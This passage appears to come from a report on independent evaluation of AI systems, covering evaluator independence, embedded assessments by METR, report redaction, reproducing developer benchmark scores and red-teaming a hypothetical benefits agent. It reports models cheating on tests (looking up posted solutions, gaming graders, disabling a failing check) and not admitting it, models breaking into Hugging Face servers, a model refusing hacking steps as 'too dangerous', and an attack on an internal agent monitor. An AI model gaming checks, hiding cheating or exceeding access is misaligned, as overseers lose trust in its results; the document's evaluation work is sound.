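A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that average pollution had also fallen by 0.21 standard deviations at the reformed plants compared with the others. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an honest report because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings.

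The researchers introduced all four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They found some non-experimental evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped on its own, and they argue that the parts support each other. Without rechecks, for example, an auditor could take both the higher fee and a bribe.

### How far the result applies to AI

The conflict of interest is the same in both cases, and the experiment suggests that changing who pays evaluators may do more than looking for evaluators of better character. Gujarat's rules on qualifications and rotation had not been enough, which is a reason to doubt plans for AI evaluators that rely mainly on certificates and codes of conduct.

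But the 80% figure can't be used to predict what would happen in AI evaluation. Gujarat's auditors often reported numbers they had probably never measured, and nobody has shown that AI evaluators do this. An AI evaluator is more likely to slant a judgement or stop looking for problems too early, and both are harder to catch.

Rechecking was also easier. Two chemists who sample the same chimney with the same equipment should get similar readings. Two red teams may get very different results from the same agent because one is more skilled, so a gap between them doesn't prove that either was dishonest. Results on the sealed questions should vary less, since those questions have fixed answers. AI is easier to recheck than a factory in one respect, because a factory's emissions change from week to week, while the ministry can keep the tested version of the agent and run the same questions again.

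Random assignment needs a fair number of interchangeable evaluators. Gujarat had 42 auditing firms in the first year of the experiment. Far fewer groups can examine the most advanced AI models, and choosing at random among two or three would achieve little. Random assignment would work better for the benefits office, because many more firms could mark its entitlement questions.

Finally, the plants cleaned up because they expected the regulator, which could fine them or cut off their electricity, to act on accurate readings. A truthful report might change a developer's behaviour less if it goes to an authority with no such powers, like Britain's institute.

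### Who pays

An evaluator that takes no money from a developer may still depend on it in other ways. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment, but that Anthropic gave it free use of its models, which METR needed mostly to analyse data. That free use is worth little compared with a fee, but Anthropic also controls access to the company, which is worth much more to METR.

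Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate its models. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) announced that Accenture staff would red-team the models and test their safeguards from inside Anthropic's offices. Each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will fund the work directly while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better. Neither kind of funding exists yet.

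Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which puts it close to a second party in NIST's terms. Under the independence requirement in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is big enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, but its evaluation team might not be.

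The ministry could avoid the problem by collecting the same fee from all six bidders before assigning evaluators, then paying each evaluator whether or not the agent passes. The fee has to cover the work. If it takes 20 minutes to run and judge one attempted breach, 1,000 attempts take 333 hours, or nearly nine weeks for one person. An evaluator whose bid allows for two weeks must be planning to automate most of the attempts or skip some. Governments often buy from the lowest bidder, and choosing evaluators that way could lead to the same cheap audits as in Gujarat.

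An *evaluation clearinghouse* could make the arrangement permanent. This office would take developers' fees, assign evaluators from an approved list, and receive each report no later than the developer does. It could also record every test, including those that developers would rather not disclose, and keep two agencies from paying for the same test of the same version. The approved list would be its weak point, because large evaluators who wrote the entry requirements could keep out newcomers, and developers who wrote them could keep out the evaluators best at finding faults.

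### What the evaluator must be able to do

The evaluator of the benefits agent needs people who know the entitlement rules, people who can compute a margin of error, and red-teamers who can lie convincingly on the phone. Few organisations have all three. Brundage and colleagues suggest subcontracting or forming a consortium in such cases.

The evaluator also needs good security, because it will hold the sealed questions and perhaps an unreleased product. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid use of public AI models, and in May somebody probed its systems and tried to get internal data through an endpoint that METR had accidentally exposed. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security afterwards. The ministry should probably trust an evaluator that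 reports such incidents more than one that claims never to have had any, but it should still inspect both.

*Accreditation* is the usual way to check competence in older industries. The international standard for testing laboratories, ISO/IEC 17025, requires a laboratory to show that it is impartial, its staff are competent, its methods work and it knows how uncertain its results are. An accreditation body sends assessors to examine the laboratory, then accredits it only for particular tests, so accreditation for electrical safety doesn't show that a laboratory can test a chatbot.

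The standard suits the sealed questions well because the method is the same every time, and two laboratories can run the same 200 questions and compare scores. It suits red-teaming less well, because attackers have to change their methods as the agent's defences change. An accreditor could still check that the evaluator logs every attempt, applies the ministry's definition of a breach and trains its staff, but the log won't show whether the attacks were any good.

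Britain's assurance roadmap starts with the people who assess AI systems instead of laboratories. It sets out plans for a code of ethics and a skills framework, followed by professional certification. This is sensible while the methods are unsettled, although a certified assessor can still have a conflict of interest. Brundage and colleagues want an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI, with several tiers and endorsements for specialities. A ministry could then require, say, a cybersecurity endorsement for certain tests.

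The ministry can choose among four broad kinds of evaluator.

| Evaluator | Usual source of money | Main strength | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory, such as the AI Security Institute | Taxpayers | Access to classified information; no fees from developers | Political pressure; the government may also be a customer |
| Federally funded research centre, such as Lincoln Laboratory | The agency that sponsors it | Security clearances; limits on outside work | Reluctance to criticise the sponsor |
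| Accredited private laboratory | Usually the developer | Capacity and repeatable methods | Repeat business; accreditation covers only settled methods |
| Nonprofit, such as METR | Mostly donors | Specialist knowledge of advanced models; no shareholders | Few staff; ties to donors and companies; access only by permission |

A government laboratory or research centre is probably the best choice for a test about biological weapons, because the evaluators need security clearances. An accredited private laboratory could run the sealed questions for the benefits agent cheaply, provided that the ministry paid it. The ministry could then hire a separate team for red-teaming and spend most of its effort on finding a good one.

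### What the evaluator may see

An evaluator that can only type questions and read answers will miss a lot. Suppose the benefits agent looks up the record of a claimant's neighbour but doesn't mention it. The database log would show this, but the conversation wouldn't. So the evaluator needs the logs, a copy of the payment software, a set of invented claimants and the developer's instructions to the agent. It doesn't need to know how the developer trained the model unless it finds something odd.

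For the most advanced models, Brundage and colleagues define four *AI Assurance Levels*, which describe how much confidence an audit can support:

- AAL-1 corresponds to the best current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can speak mainly about the properties of a particular system. They recommend it as the starting point for frontier AI in general.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company. They recommend it as a near-term goal for the leading developers.
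- AAL-3 takes still less on trust and covers more of the company's systems and processes. It isn't feasible yet.
- AAL-4 would let the auditor rule out any deception by the company serious enough to matter. This isn't feasible either.

Depending on the level of the audit, an auditor might interview staff and see the model's internal workings, its training processes, records of how the company uses its computing power, and minutes of its safety decisions. At the levels now feasible, an audit can't rule out serious deception, so a government that relies on one still has to trust the developer to some extent. It could reduce the need for that trust by making it an offence to mislead an evaluator.

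An *embedded assessment* gives outsiders employee-like access to a developer, usually in its offices. Charnock and colleagues point out that inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and meat production. They argue that an evaluator should see as much as an employee who does similar risk assessments, and that the developer should give reasons for refusing any request. At a minimum, they want evaluators to cover how the developer monitors its own AI agents, what restrictions it places on them, and whether its models are aligned, meaning they pursue the goals their developers intend.

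They also compare weaker and stronger terms for such an assessment.

| Choice | Weakest option | Strongest option | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | A fixed period | Continuous | Continuous; regular reviews until that is feasible |
| Timing | When the developer chooses | Unannounced, when the evaluator chooses | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Publication | Nothing | A detailed report | A detailed report at least every quarter |
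| Unresolved dangers | No procedure | Report them to a government body | Tell a senior safety employee, then the board; tell the government if those fail |

Working on site is more secure because the evaluator can study sensitive material without taking it away. But it also exposes trade secrets unrelated to the test to the evaluator and takes up the developer's staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervision, separate work areas, and waiting periods before an evaluator can move to a competitor.

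### Embedded evaluators so far

In the first such assessment, in March 2026, a single METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. METR had already begun a broader exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

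Evaluators can work inside a company and still see rather little. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's servers in July, staff from METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They couldn't question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. There was so much material that they had to rely on AI agents for much of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable.

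In October, Anthropic announced a longer arrangement. Six METR employees now have workspace, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

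OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has also committed to giving independent evaluators employee-like access, according to Charnock and colleagues. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have signalled general support for the approach, which falls short of a commitment. The AI Evaluator Forum has also endorsed embedded assessments and outlined minimum conditions for making them credible.

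Governments have no role in these arrangements. The companies invited the evaluators, negotiated what they may examine, and can presumably end the arrangements. For a government-set test, the ministry would have to guarantee the evaluator's access by contract or law, so that the developer couldn't withdraw it after a bad result.

### Who may edit or delay the report

METR's 11 weeks at Anthropic are the best available example of how redaction works in practice. Anthropic could decline individual requests, though *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR got more access than it had expected. METR kept sole control of its methods and conclusions. It could freely publish its judgment that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before.

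METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to reveal that redactions had happened and whether they mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers therefore know roughly where evidence is missing, but they have to take METR's word for what it contains.

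Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions by saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. This is a reasonable defense, since an evaluation that sped up the whole industry would do some harm. But it also serves Anthropic's interests, and outsiders cannot tell how many of the redactions it justifies.

The access still had some value for the public, and a redaction right doesn't necessarily stop an evaluator from disagreeing in public. Anthropic had said publicly in August that AI wasn't yet doubling the speed of its research. METR read the private version of the company's report and told readers that Anthropic's central estimate there was only just below double, and that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed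 that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's own early-warning threshold.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) objects to any reliance on evaluators' private judgement. Cotra argues that the science of how people might lose control of AI is at an early stage, with no settled ways to measure the danger, and that nobody can develop standards from evidence they can't see. A financial auditor can keep accounts private because everyone agrees how to read them. The objection applies strongly to METR's assessment but only weakly to the benefits office, where anyone can check a weekly payment of $242.

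The ministry's best protection is to have two versions of the report. The evaluator sends the full version to the ministry and the developer on the same day. The developer can then point out factual errors, which Brundage and colleagues consider part of a fair procedure, and propose cuts to the public version. It must give a reason for each cut, and someone at the ministry who isn't waiting for the agent decides whether to accept it. The public version marks every cut and states whether the conclusion depends on the removed material.

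Delays in publishing need a time limit. Leading developers release a new model about every two months, so a report published 30 days late has lost half its useful life. Some delays are justified, such as when the developer hasn't yet fixed a flaw. But the ministry should set the longest delay in advance, perhaps 14 days for ordinary findings, and publish the report automatically when it ends.

### Legal protection for testers

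Much of what red-teamers do could break the developer's terms of use, privacy law or the law on computer misuse, depending on the country. They pretend to be claimants, try to obtain other people's files and look for ways around a company's security.

Brundage and colleagues recommend *safe harbours*, rules that protect people who test in good faith. They would limit this protection to testers who follow established good practice, and they warn against a gap in which nobody is liable for harm. The rules should protect a tester who persuades the agent to reveal an invented claimant's address, but not one who uses a real claimant's file and then leaves it on a train.

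For a government test, the ministry can do most of this with a letter that authorises named people to attack a named version of the agent between two dates, lists what they may not touch, and requires the developer to agree in writing not to sue over anything within those limits. The letter should also specify who must report a serious flaw to whom. Otherwise, a tester who finds one in someone else's software may not know whether a confidentiality agreement forbids reporting it. Independent researchers whom no ministry has hired would have no such letter, so they need the safe harbour more.

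### Who checks the evaluator

Gujarat's rechecks can be applied to AI evaluations fairly directly. Suppose the evaluator reports four breaches in 1,000 attempts, the most that the stricter rule allows, but has wrongly marked ten others as harmless. The ministry asks a second team to reread a random 200 of the 996 attempts marked harmless, without telling the team why. The sample has an 89% chance of including at least one of the ten hidden breaches. If there were only one hidden breach, the chance of including it would be just 20%, but a single mislabelled reply is probably an honest mistake.

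Rereading can't reveal attacks that the evaluator never tried. To check for such gaps, the ministry can plant, say, ten known weaknesses in a copy of the agent and see how many the evaluator finds. An evaluator that finds only two shouldn't be testing the real agent. The weaknesses must resemble real faults, though, or the exercise will reward people who are good at spotting planted ones.

The ministry should also be careful how it rewards accuracy, because a bonus for every breach would lead evaluators to report harmless replies as breaches. It is safer to tie pay to agreement with an independent recheck, as Gujarat's scheme did in its second year.

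At the national level, Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. The nonprofit could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards. The American board was created after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, and it would be better to set up an equivalent before AI has its first scandal. But with only a few qualified evaluators, the nonprofit would find it hard to revoke an evaluator's accreditation or to hire inspectors who had never worked for any of them.

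### Are the evaluators too close to the companies?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it isn't independent enough, it has too few people, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it has. Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself under the rules for financial auditors.

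The complaint about authority is the hardest to answer. Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners who work inside banks, but banks can't dismiss their examiners. On staffing, the autumn assessment used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people, which is very few for a company of Anthropic's size.

Gyges disputes more than METR has ever claimed. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* states that the organisation had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR also discloses its ties, takes no fee and has published disagreements with Anthropic. It could still be biased in what it chooses to look at, but readers have something to judge it by, which they don't have for an evaluator that discloses nothing.

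A related charge is that too many evaluators come from *effective altruism*, a movement whose followers try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Many of them see AI as a threat to human survival. METR began as part of the Alignment Research Center. Open Philanthropy, one of the movement's largest funders, recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the center in 2022. Open Philanthropy's co-chief executive at the time, Holden Karnofsky, is married to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic. But the grants came before METR became a separate organisation. People who worry about dangerous AI were also naturally among the first to learn how to test for it, so excluding them all would leave governments with very few experts.

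These two kinds of closeness could bias an evaluator in opposite directions. Friends at a company might make it lenient, while a conviction that AI is extremely dangerous might make it see danger too readily. The two biases may not cancel out. A shared outlook can also narrow what evaluators look for, so that they study catastrophes closely and pay little attention to harms such as a family losing its rent money.

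Government-set criteria help with some of this. An evaluator who has to ask the ministry's 200 questions and grade the answers with its key has little room to let a personal outlook affect the results. Red-teaming leaves much more room for that. Waiting periods and recusal rules would deal with the most obvious conflicts of interest. For the rest, the ministry could give the same agent to two teams from different backgrounds, perhaps a security firm and a group of former claims officers, and publish the number of breaches each team finds.

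## Reproducing the developer's results

The developer of the benefits agent will have tested it before the evaluator arrives. Suppose the developer reports 94% in its bid, on 500 questions of its own, but the evaluator repeats the test and gets 89%, which is below the pass mark of 90%.

The ministry could ignore the developer's score and rely on its sealed questions, but developers usually report many more tests than an outsider has time to run. If the ministry picks a few of those tests and the evaluator can reproduce the results, the ministry has some reason to believe the rest.

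### Repeating the test or testing the claim

The simplest check is to rerun the test with the developer's own questions, code and settings. If the score holds, the developer reported it accurately and it wasn't a lucky run. But a rerun repeats the test's faults, so if the agent memorised the questions during training, or the answer key is wrong, the evaluator will get the same misleading score.

The evaluator can also rebuild the test by writing new code from the developer's description and using the same questions. A matching score shows that the result doesn't depend on a quirk of the developer's software. A different score often means that the description left something out.

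The evaluator can instead write new questions to test whether the agent calculates entitlements correctly, which is the claim behind the score. Memorised answers don't help with these. In NIST's terms, a rerun checks benchmark accuracy, while new questions are a better guide to generalized accuracy. But a lower score is hard to interpret, because the new questions may be harder. The ministry's 200 sealed questions already serve this purpose, so the evaluator can start with a rerun.

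### Preparing the rerun

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a guide for outside evaluators on automated testing. It builds on NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on that draft in January. The guide doesn't cover red-teaming and says that agents raise extra problems, but most of its steps suit the entitlement questions.

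The evaluator first registers a plan. Under the guide, this means writing, reviewing and approving the experiments and a draft report before getting the model. The plan should state how large a gap between the developer's score and the evaluator's score matters. For example, the ministry might decide that the developer's score has failed to reproduce if the whole 95% interval for the gap lies beyond two points.

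Next, the evaluator confirms that it has the version the developer tested. If the agent runs on government computers, the developer can supply a cryptographic fingerprint of the tested files, and the evaluator can check that its own copy matches. If the agent runs on the developer's servers, the evaluator has to rely on a version number and the developer's word, though it can also compare a few of the agent's answers with the developer's records.

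The evaluator then asks for everything that could affect the score: the agent's instructions, its tools, the length limits on its answers, the number of attempts, the marking code, and whether safeguards were on. It also needs *item-level logs*, which record what the agent did on each question, what it answered and how the developer marked it. If the developer reports a score of 94%, the logs show which 470 questions the agent got right, so the evaluator can find exactly where the two runs differ instead of having only a total to compare.

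The evaluator runs a small pilot first. If the agent gets 9 of the first 20 questions right and the developer's logs show 19 correct on the same questions, something is probably broken, and the evaluator can find the fault before spending money on the other 480.

### Elicitation

Scores often differ because elicitation differs. The AI Security Institute lists several elicitation methods: rewording the prompt, changing settings such as the randomness of the output, training the model further, breaking its safeguards, and building software around it that lets it use tools or check its work. An evaluator who does little of this may get a much lower score than the model is capable of.

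How hard an evaluator should work on improving the prompts depends on the claim being tested. The benefits office will run the agent as the developer delivers it, so the evaluator should test it that way. A better prompt that raised accuracy to 96% would be irrelevant unless the developer adopted it. But with a dangerous capability, the evaluator should try to beat the developer's score. If a developer reports that its model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks, and an evaluator gets 45% by working harder on the prompts, then the developer's test understated the danger and the ministry should use the higher figure.

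Evaluators can also get too high a score if they adjust the prompt on the same questions they use for the final score. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 wordings on the 200 sealed questions, and the agent's true accuracy with each is 88%. If the scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would average about 92% by luck alone. Scores on the same questions tend to rise and fall together, so the gain would be smaller, but it would still come from luck.

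The network's guide calls this one of the most common and consequential mistakes in elicitation. It recommends splitting the questions into three sets with no overlap: two to five questions for exploring and, as a rule of thumb, 70% to 80% for tuning and the remaining 20% to 30% for the reported score. On a 500-question test, that would leave only 100 to 150 questions for the score, with a margin of error of five or six points either way. The ministry can do better by tuning on the 50 published questions and keeping all the sealed ones for reporting. The evaluator should also ask whether the developer tuned the agent on any of its own 500 questions, since a rerun would reproduce any inflation in the score that resulted.

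Finally, the evaluator should run each question several times, because a model's answers can vary even when its *temperature*, the setting that controls how random its output is, has been set to zero. This variation comes partly from how the provider's computers batch requests. The evaluator should also ask the developer for the logs of all its runs, in case the reported 94% was the best of five.

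### Where government testers disagreed

The network's members have tried testing the same models together three times. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024), as it was then called, ran a pilot in October and November 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Llama 3.1 405B on the same public questions.

| Institute | School arithmetic (GSM8k), % correct | Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0), F1 score |
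|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2 (89.9 before debugging) | 77.5 |
| Britain | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

(The F1 score combines how many of a model's answers are right with how many of the right answers it finds.)

On arithmetic, the institutes shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. They traced the gap to how their software picked the final answer out of the model's text and to limits on how long the model could reason. Singapore's score then rose by 6.3 points with the same model. If Singapore had been checking a developer's claim of 96%, the fault in its own test might have led it to accuse the developer of exaggerating. A gap of 1.6 points remained between Britain and the United States. The American and Singaporean institutes had put the same eight worked examples in their prompts, so Britain's different choice of examples may explain some of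 that gap.

The reading scores differed because the institutes deliberately tried different prompts. The American team told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving its instructions, while the British and Singaporean teams gave basic ones. This largely explains the gap of nearly ten points between the American and British scores. None of the three scores is wrong, but a reader who saw only one wouldn't know how much effort had gone into the prompt.

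Singapore, Japan and Britain led the second exercise, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea also took part. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes how participants tested models' safeguards in languages from Cantonese to Telugu. A single AI model served as the automatic judge. After feedback from this round, the organisers of the next one kept the judges' verdicts off the human markers' main sheet to avoid influencing the markers.

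The third exercise, on agents, was the most ambitious. According to Adan and colleagues, the same members took part except the United States. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report two strands of work in *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains*.

In the first strand, Singapore ran 156 fraud and data-leakage tasks per language on two agents, and the members marked the results in nine languages. France and South Korea also ran their own variations. The two AI judges often disagreed with the human markers about whether an agent had passed, one in 15% to 36% of cases, depending on the language, and the other in 23% to 41%. The judges were usually more lenient than the humans. In one task, they classified a request to move money from stolen accounts into a personal account as harmless. Institutes that used different judges could easily get different scores for the same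 behaviour.

In the second strand, Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two other models on hacking puzzles from two public benchmarks, Cybench and Intercode. They started from a shared set-up and changed one setting at a time. Most changes mattered less than expected:

- Raising the temperature from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average Intercode score by about 39%. The other model's success rate was largely unaffected.
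- One model ran out of its budget of 2.5 million tokens (words or pieces of words) on about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts. But doubling the budget barely improved its success rate, so an evaluator can't assume that an agent failed because it reached a limit.
- Removing a programming tool lowered scores somewhat, but the agents usually found a way round. For example, they ran Python through the command line.
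- Across ten attempts, one model both solved and failed 49% of the Intercode tasks, and the other did so on 57%. A single attempt at each task would therefore be a poor guide to which tasks a model can solve. The uncertainty in the success rate shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

Some tasks were also faulty. The instructions for one Intercode task referred to "encrypt.txt" when the real file was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. On another task, both models failed all ten times, and one transcript showed that the agent couldn't download a file that the researchers could open in an ordinary browser.

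Adan and colleagues found no later joint exercise by the whole network. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) reports a smaller one by Singapore and South Korea on agents that leak data during routine work, without an attacker.

### Comparing the scores question by question

If the ministry treats the developer's and the evaluator's scores as separate samples, the 95% interval for the gap is

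0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.94 × 0.06/500 + 0.89 × 0.11/500)

or about 1.6 to 8.4 points. But the two runs used the same questions, and the item-level logs allow a better comparison.

| | Right in the evaluator's run | Wrong in the evaluator's run |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the developer's run | 430 | 40 |
| Wrong in the developer's run | 15 | 15 |

The whole gap comes from the 55 questions on which the runs disagree. The paired interval is

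0.05 ± 1.96 × √(40 + 15 − (40 − 15)²/500) / 500

or about 2.1 to 7.9 points. It is narrower because a question that is hard in one run tends to be hard in the other. The improvement is small, but here it matters. Under the ministry's plan, the score fails to reproduce if the whole interval lies beyond two points. The paired interval meets that condition and the other one doesn't.

If the runs differed only by chance, the 55 questions should split roughly evenly. A split as uneven as 40 to 15 would happen only about once in a thousand times, so the runs almost certainly differ in some systematic way. The split doesn't show what that difference is or which score is closer to the truth. The 89% score also doesn't prove that the agent falls short, because its 95% interval, about 86% to 91.5%, includes the pass mark.

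### Innocent reasons for a gap

The evaluator should first find out whether the agent gave different answers or the two sides marked the same answers differently. It can do this without rerunning the agent, by marking the developer's saved answers with its own software. If the score stays at 94%, marking didn't cause the gap. It should also check its software against a sample that people have marked. After that, it can change one setting at a time until the scores match.

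The agent itself may be running badly. The network's guide warns that a provider may degrade a model, for example by storing its numbers at lower precision to save money, reducing the length of text it can handle, or formatting its instructions wrongly. The same model can therefore have noticeably different abilities depending on the provider. The guide suggests comparing early results with the developer's published scores to catch such problems.

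That is good advice, but an evaluator that looks for bugs only when its score is too low will fix the faults that lower the agent's score and miss those that raise it. The evaluator should therefore make the same checks when the scores agree.

The agent's version may also have changed. If the developer fixes a privacy fault between its own test and the evaluator's, the agent may become more cautious and ask for documents where it used to give an answer. The rules can also change. If benefit rates rose in July and the answer key dates from May, an agent that looks up current rates will give the right answer and be marked wrong.

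An agent may also score low because it refuses some of the work. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by British and American government testers and others, gives an example from Cybench. A model's score was unexpectedly low, and the transcripts showed that the model had declined some key steps as "too dangerous". The score partly reflected this unwillingness, so it was a poor measure of the model's hacking skill.

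### When the agent finds the answers

A high score can be wrong because the agent cheated. Agents are especially prone to cheating because the tools they need for a task, such as web access and code execution, also give them ways to bypass it. In late 2025 CAISI used AI models to search its old test logs for cheating, then had people check the successful cases. It found two main kinds of cheating.

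In *solution contamination*, the agent finds information that it wouldn't have in real use. The hacking puzzles in Cybench come from past competitions, and many players have posted their solutions online. OpenAI's GPT-5 found and used such solutions in three cases, and its older o3 model did so in one. In another test, which asked models to fix old software bugs, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the software that already contained the fix. CAISI had also accidentally left the answer to one puzzle in a settings file, where agents found it. Solution contamination differs from contamination of the training data because the agent finds the answer during the test, so even a newly written question is vulnerable if the agent can reach its answer.

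In *grader gaming*, the agent passes the automated marking without doing the task. One exercise required a model to crash a server by exploiting a particular flaw. GPT-4o instead kept sending random data until the server stopped responding, and the software counted that as a success. On five of 498 bug-fixing tasks, OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests with code that wouldn't have properly fixed the bug, in one case by disabling the check that was failing.

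Successful cheating was relatively rare in most of CAISI's tests, but attempts were much more common. Newer models also try to cheat. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute reported attempts by every model it tested, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Frontier Model Evaluations Show They Cheat* (2026). The models didn't reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often didn't mention it in their written reasoning. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives attempt rates on cyber tests ranging from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The institute found no clear link between a model's ability and how often it tried to cheat, and thought the details of its training mattered more. It also cautioned that "cheating" in this sense doesn't have to involve an intent to deceive.

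A rerun won't necessarily expose cheating. If the evaluator copies the developer's set-up exactly, it also copies any loophole, and the two scores may match. If the evaluator happens to close the loophole, its score will drop and it may not know why. CAISI had been running the bug-fixing test with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The test's documentation didn't clearly specify a setting, so CAISI learned of the difference only by reading the transcripts that the others had published.

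CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* describes how CAISI changed its tests. Its coding tests now run entirely offline, and its cyber tests allow agents to install software and visit only approved sites. CAISI also rewrote its instructions, some of which had been vague or too strict. They now state, for example, that crashing the server by any other method counts as a failure. However, an offline test will underestimate the benefits agent if the agent will look up current rates online when the office uses it. The evaluator could give the agent a copy of the official rates page and block everything else.

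### Reading the transcripts

The evaluator should read both transcripts for each of the 55 questions on which the runs disagree. At five minutes a transcript, this takes about nine hours. The evaluator should also read a random sample of the 430 questions answered correctly in both runs, since a shortcut that worked both times wouldn't show up as a disagreement. Dubois and colleagues suggest examining successes that took suspiciously few steps, runs that came close to a limit, and cases where the agent solved hard tasks but failed easy ones.

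Evaluators need software to help read the logs of longer tests. Dubois and colleagues lay out seven steps: decide what the analysis is for, put the logs in a database, explore them, narrow the question, build a *scanner* (any automatic method of finding a pattern in the logs), check it against human judgement, and analyse the results. Their search for words such as "sorry" and "dangerous" missed many refusals, because different models refuse in different words. They then had a language model sort each transcript into one of four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

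Scanners that use language models can start doing the task in a transcript instead of judging it, or report things that aren't there. Requiring a scanner to cite the relevant lines reduces false reports. People should check a sample of what it flagged and what it didn't, ideally without knowing the scanner's verdict.

This reading can itself be hard to reproduce. Pilditch and Voudouris (2026), in *Transect*, describe an evaluation that generated almost 13 million tokens. They warn that AI assistants leave evaluators a lot of freedom in interpreting such a record, so two honest teams might reach different conclusions. Their software helps evaluators check each interpretation against the original transcript. The evaluator of the benefits agent should also save the scanner's instructions and version so that others can rerun it.

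Suppose the transcripts explain 32 of the 40 questions that the agent got right only for the developer. In 14 cases, the evaluator had set too short a limit, which cut off the agent's answer. In the other 18, the agent had opened a folder of worked cases that the developer had left on its test computer, and the folder contained the answer. The evaluator's copy of the test had no such folder. The remaining eight look like chance, as do the 15 questions that the agent got right only for the evaluator.

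The evaluator corrects its limit and reruns all 500 questions, and the agent gets 458 right (91.6%). The developer's score is 93.8% (452 out of 482) if the ministry drops the 18 questions answered from the folder, or 90.4% (452 out of 500) if it marks them wrong. Marking them wrong is fairer, because the agent got none of them right in the evaluator's first run, when it had no folder to consult. As with disputed questions, the plan should have included a rule for this.

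The gap has shrunk from 5 points to 1.2. The original gap doesn't have to mean that anyone lied, because the developer may not have known that the agent could open the folder. Both scores are now slightly above the pass mark, but the 95% interval for each still includes 90%. The ministry therefore can't tell from the developer's questions whether the agent is good enough, and has to rely on the sealed ones.

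## Trying to breach the operating boundaries

The evaluator has to attack the benefits agent to find out whether a persistent caller could get it to pay without an officer's approval or to read out a neighbour's file, because the sealed questions can't show this.

A red-team exercise can look for faults that the developer should repair, or it can measure how often attacks succeed. These aims need different designs. A team looking for faults should drop an unpromising line of attack after an hour and pursue a promising one for a week, but this makes its success rate per attempt unreliable. The ministry needs a reliable rate to compare with its 1% ceiling, and it also wants the faults found, so it has to plan for both.

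### From a boundary to a breach

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, a procedure for developers, in February 2025. The first step is to turn a rule for users into a requirement for safeguards. For example, "Claimants may not obtain other people's records" becomes "the system must prevent claimants from obtaining other people's records". Ideally, the developer also notes which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.

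The ministry then has to define exactly what counts as a breach. For the payment boundary, it could count any payment that the office's software releases unless a named officer has already approved that claimant and that exact amount. An agent that changes an approved $242 to $342 would then commit a breach. A program can check this against the payment log, so nobody has to interpret a conversation.

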